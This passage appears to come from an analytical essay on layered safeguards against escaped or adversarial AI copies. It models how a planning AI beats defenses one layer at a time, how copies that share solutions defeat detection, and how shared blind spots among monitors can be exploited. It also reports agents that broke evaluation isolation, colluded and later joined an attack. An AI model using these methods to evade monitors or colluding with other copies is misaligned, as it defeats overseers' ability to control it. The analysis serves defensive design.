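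Giving two drugs in sequence has a similar effect, but the doctor creates the separate steps. A planner can create separate steps even while all the safeguards are running, if it can learn about each safeguard separately.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the value of keeping partial progress with two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins them into larger units, so an interruption costs him only a few parts. With a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000.)

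Simon concluded that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are along the way. Evolution can therefore keep partial progress, for example when a mutant resistant to one drug of a combination survives in a place that only that drug reaches. A good combination works by removing such intermediate forms. An AI that plans can also keep partial progress, such as a note in a file, which may outlast the copy of the AI that wrote it.

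### Feedback, memory, rehearsal and sharing

Remembering failed attempts helps an adversary little unless it can tell which layer stopped it. Suppose there are three layers, each with 100 possible approaches of which only one works, and the adversary never repeats a combination that has failed. It needs about 500,000 tries on average if it learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, but about 150 if it also learns which layer stopped it.

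An adversary that meets defenses in sequence gets some feedback from each attempt, because it can see how far it got. A hosting company that rejects a customer usually does so right away. Detection gives slower and vaguer feedback, since a copy may run for days before a provider shuts it down, and the shutdown may not reveal how the provider detected it.

An adversary can use what it has learned only while the safeguards stay the same. If defenders replaced all three layers after every 100 tries, so that old solutions no longer worked, the planner would have to solve all three before the next change. This would take about 1,200 tries on average instead of 300. If they replaced the layers after every ten tries, it would take about 88,000. Real updates seldom remove every old weakness, so frequent changes would probably help less than these figures suggest.

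Safe rehearsal matters because it lets an adversary fail as often as it likes, whereas defenders may notice a real attempt. The table assumes that the planner solves the layers one at a time, and that each failed try has some chance of alerting defenders, who then stop the planner for good.

| Chance that defenders notice a failed try | Planner beats one layer | Planner beats three | Planner beats six |
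|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% | 57% |
| 1% | 50% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |

If each try at a layer succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders notice a failed try with probability *d*, the planner beats one layer with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) and all *k* layers with that probability raised to the power *k*. So if detection ends the whole effort, each added layer again reduces the planner's chance of success by the same factor.

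Sharing among copies removes much of this protection. Suppose 100 copies face three layers, and defenders notice 10 percent of failed attempts and remove the copy responsible. The chance that at least one copy beats all three layers is about 7 percent if the copies work separately and over 99 percent if they share every solution. When they share, the group loses about 30 copies on average but keeps everything those copies found.

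AI agents have already pooled information on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

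The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. METR relied on AI tools for much of its analysis and describes them as often unreliable, but the agents' messages are good evidence that they pooled what they knew. These agents had not copied themselves to machines outside OpenAI's control, so the incident is evidence about cooperation, not self-replication.

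### Whether safeguards fail independently

Even the figure of 1,000,000 tries holds only if getting past one layer makes it no easier to get past another. This isn't true of bacteria with cross-resistance, and it may not be true of safeguards that share a weakness.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same situations, the risk is 10 percent, ten times as high as with the single technique. If their only overlap is a shared weakness that defeats all ten in 1 percent of cases, the total risk is still about 1 percent, and adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness does not reduce it.

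Dung and Mai then examine seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. For each one, they ask which of seven conditions could make it fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models begin early in their development to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
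- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Checking a result is about as hard as producing it.
- What a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they prefer | 5 |
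| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
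| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven conditions. A developer that used all three would still be exposed to those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, and would make a better pair if developers could combine them, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice.

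Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion in their summary, but acknowledge in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The analysis also covers only methods of training and designing AI systems, not monitoring or governance controls, so it doesn't show whether identity checks, detection and takedown would fail together against escaped copies.

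With any kind of safeguard, a technique that fails fairly often can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different situations. Suppose the first safeguard misses 10 percent of attempts. Adding a second that misses 5 percent, all of them attempts the first also misses, lets 5 percent through both. Adding instead a second that misses 20 percent, independently of the first, lets only 2 percent through.

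### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped this would make programs more reliable, but the expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

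Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all of them ran on the same million tests. Individually they were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on only about 126 tests.

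The students had worked separately, but programs from both universities failed on the same tests. Some students had overlooked the same case in a geometry problem. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Ordinary testing may also catch individual slips but miss the misunderstandings that people share.

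Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they tested. Some supporters of N-version programming still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, testing 48 programs from five coding systems. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

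Correlated failures reduced the benefit of redundancy but did not eliminate it. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that used the majority's answer failed 131 times. However, both experiments used random tests, and no adversary was looking for cases in which several programs would fail at once.

Testing can't confirm the very low risks calculated by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. To check that ten safeguards all fail together only once in 10 billion attempts, someone would have to observe tens of billions of attempts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when software has to be extremely reliable.

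### How a planner uses shared weaknesses

Two safeguards can fail together without influencing each other if the same cases are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that write software and AI systems that test it. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive if they tend to fail in the same cases.

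Suppose that 80 percent of cases are easy and 20 percent are hard, and that each of two safeguards misses 1 percent of the easy cases and 46 percent of the hard ones. Each safeguard then misses 10 percent of cases overall, and the two miss the same case about 4.2 percent of the time, nearly always a hard one. Multiplying the two overall rates would give only 1 percent, which is too low even though the safeguards fail independently within each group.

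A planner can make matters worse by learning to produce only hard cases. Both safeguards then miss 21 percent of its attempts, even though neither has become weaker, because their average miss rates no longer apply. Measurements on ordinary activity can therefore overstate how well layers protect against an adversary that looks for their shared weaknesses.

Ghanem points out that two formally independent organizations can still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. Two hosting companies that bought monitoring software based on one model might likewise overlook the same escaped copies. Ghanem recommends measuring independence for each pair of checks instead of inferring it from who runs them.

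### One strong layer instead of many

If a capable adversary can get past safeguards one at a time, defenders might do better with one strong layer than with many weak ones. If ten weak layers take five tries each, the adversary gets through all of them in 50 tries. A single layer that takes 10,000 tries would require 200 times as many. As the adversary becomes more capable, each weak layer adds even less protection.

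Money and skilled people are limited, and splitting them among many safeguards could leave every one too weak if each works well only above a certain level of investment. Splitting a fixed dose can weaken some drug combinations in the same way. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, so its designers are more likely to overlook a mistake.

This objection is sound if the layers are weak and an adversary can test them separately without anyone noticing. But it also depends on defenders having a strong layer, which they may not. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent catastrophic harm, because every technique depends on people and machines that can fail. Butler and Finelli's argument about testing also applies to a single program, so defenders could not confirm by experiment that one layer was almost perfect.

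Shutting AI systems down isn't a simple, strong layer of defense either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that powerful systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. Companies are therefore working on several layers that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and cut off their resources.

### Probing can be detected

Even a weak layer can be useful as an alarm. The number of tries needed to beat a layer doesn't account for the chance that defenders will notice them. In the earlier example, a planner needed only about 300 tries to beat three layers if no one noticed it. If defenders noticed it in 10 percent of its failed tries, it had less than a one in 1,000 chance of beating all three before being noticed.

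In a test described by Axios, running the same monitor repeatedly did not add independent layers of defense. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. With an independent 50 percent chance of detection in each run, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten.

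Defenders also have to act on the alarm. OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as false within 30 minutes. A company can do this on its own computers, but stopping an escaped copy would require cooperation from whoever controls the machine it runs on. If copies share information, defenders would have to remove the one that triggered the alarm and also stop the others or repair the weakness before the group could use it.

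### Layers of different kinds

Defenders can reduce shared weaknesses by combining safeguards that work in different ways. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different designs by chance.

For AI-written software, Ghanem suggests adding tools that apply fixed rules or mathematical proofs, because these need not miss the same faults as a language model, though each tool covers only some kinds of faults. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured stacked checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges protected little better than one layer, while a fixed-rule check and an AI judge worked almost like two independent layers. The study did not test these checks against an adversary that adapted to them.

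Using different kinds of safeguard doesn't raise the number of tries back to 1,000,000 if a planner can still solve them one at a time. The layers in the three-layer example were already completely independent, and the planner needed only 300 tries. Variety prevents one solution from defeating several layers, but limiting what an adversary can learn from each failed attempt is a separate task.

### Limits that are not puzzles

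Some limits hold however well an adversary plans. A model can't run without suitable hardware, and repeated attempts won't add memory to a computer that has too little. Copies of a model can share information without limit, but two copies that each need a whole chip can't both run at full speed on the same one.

A device that controls access to hardware differs from a lack of hardware because an adversary could probe the device for weaknesses. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorization. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist but would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to put the controls in all of them. An adversary that got around the controls would still need chips. Tuberculosis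 bacteria have likewise become resistant to bedaquiline, a drug that attacks their energy supply, though they still need energy.

Hardware limits also loosen when developers make smaller models more capable or when more people own powerful computers. They are tightest for the largest models, which need the most chips and are often the best planners.
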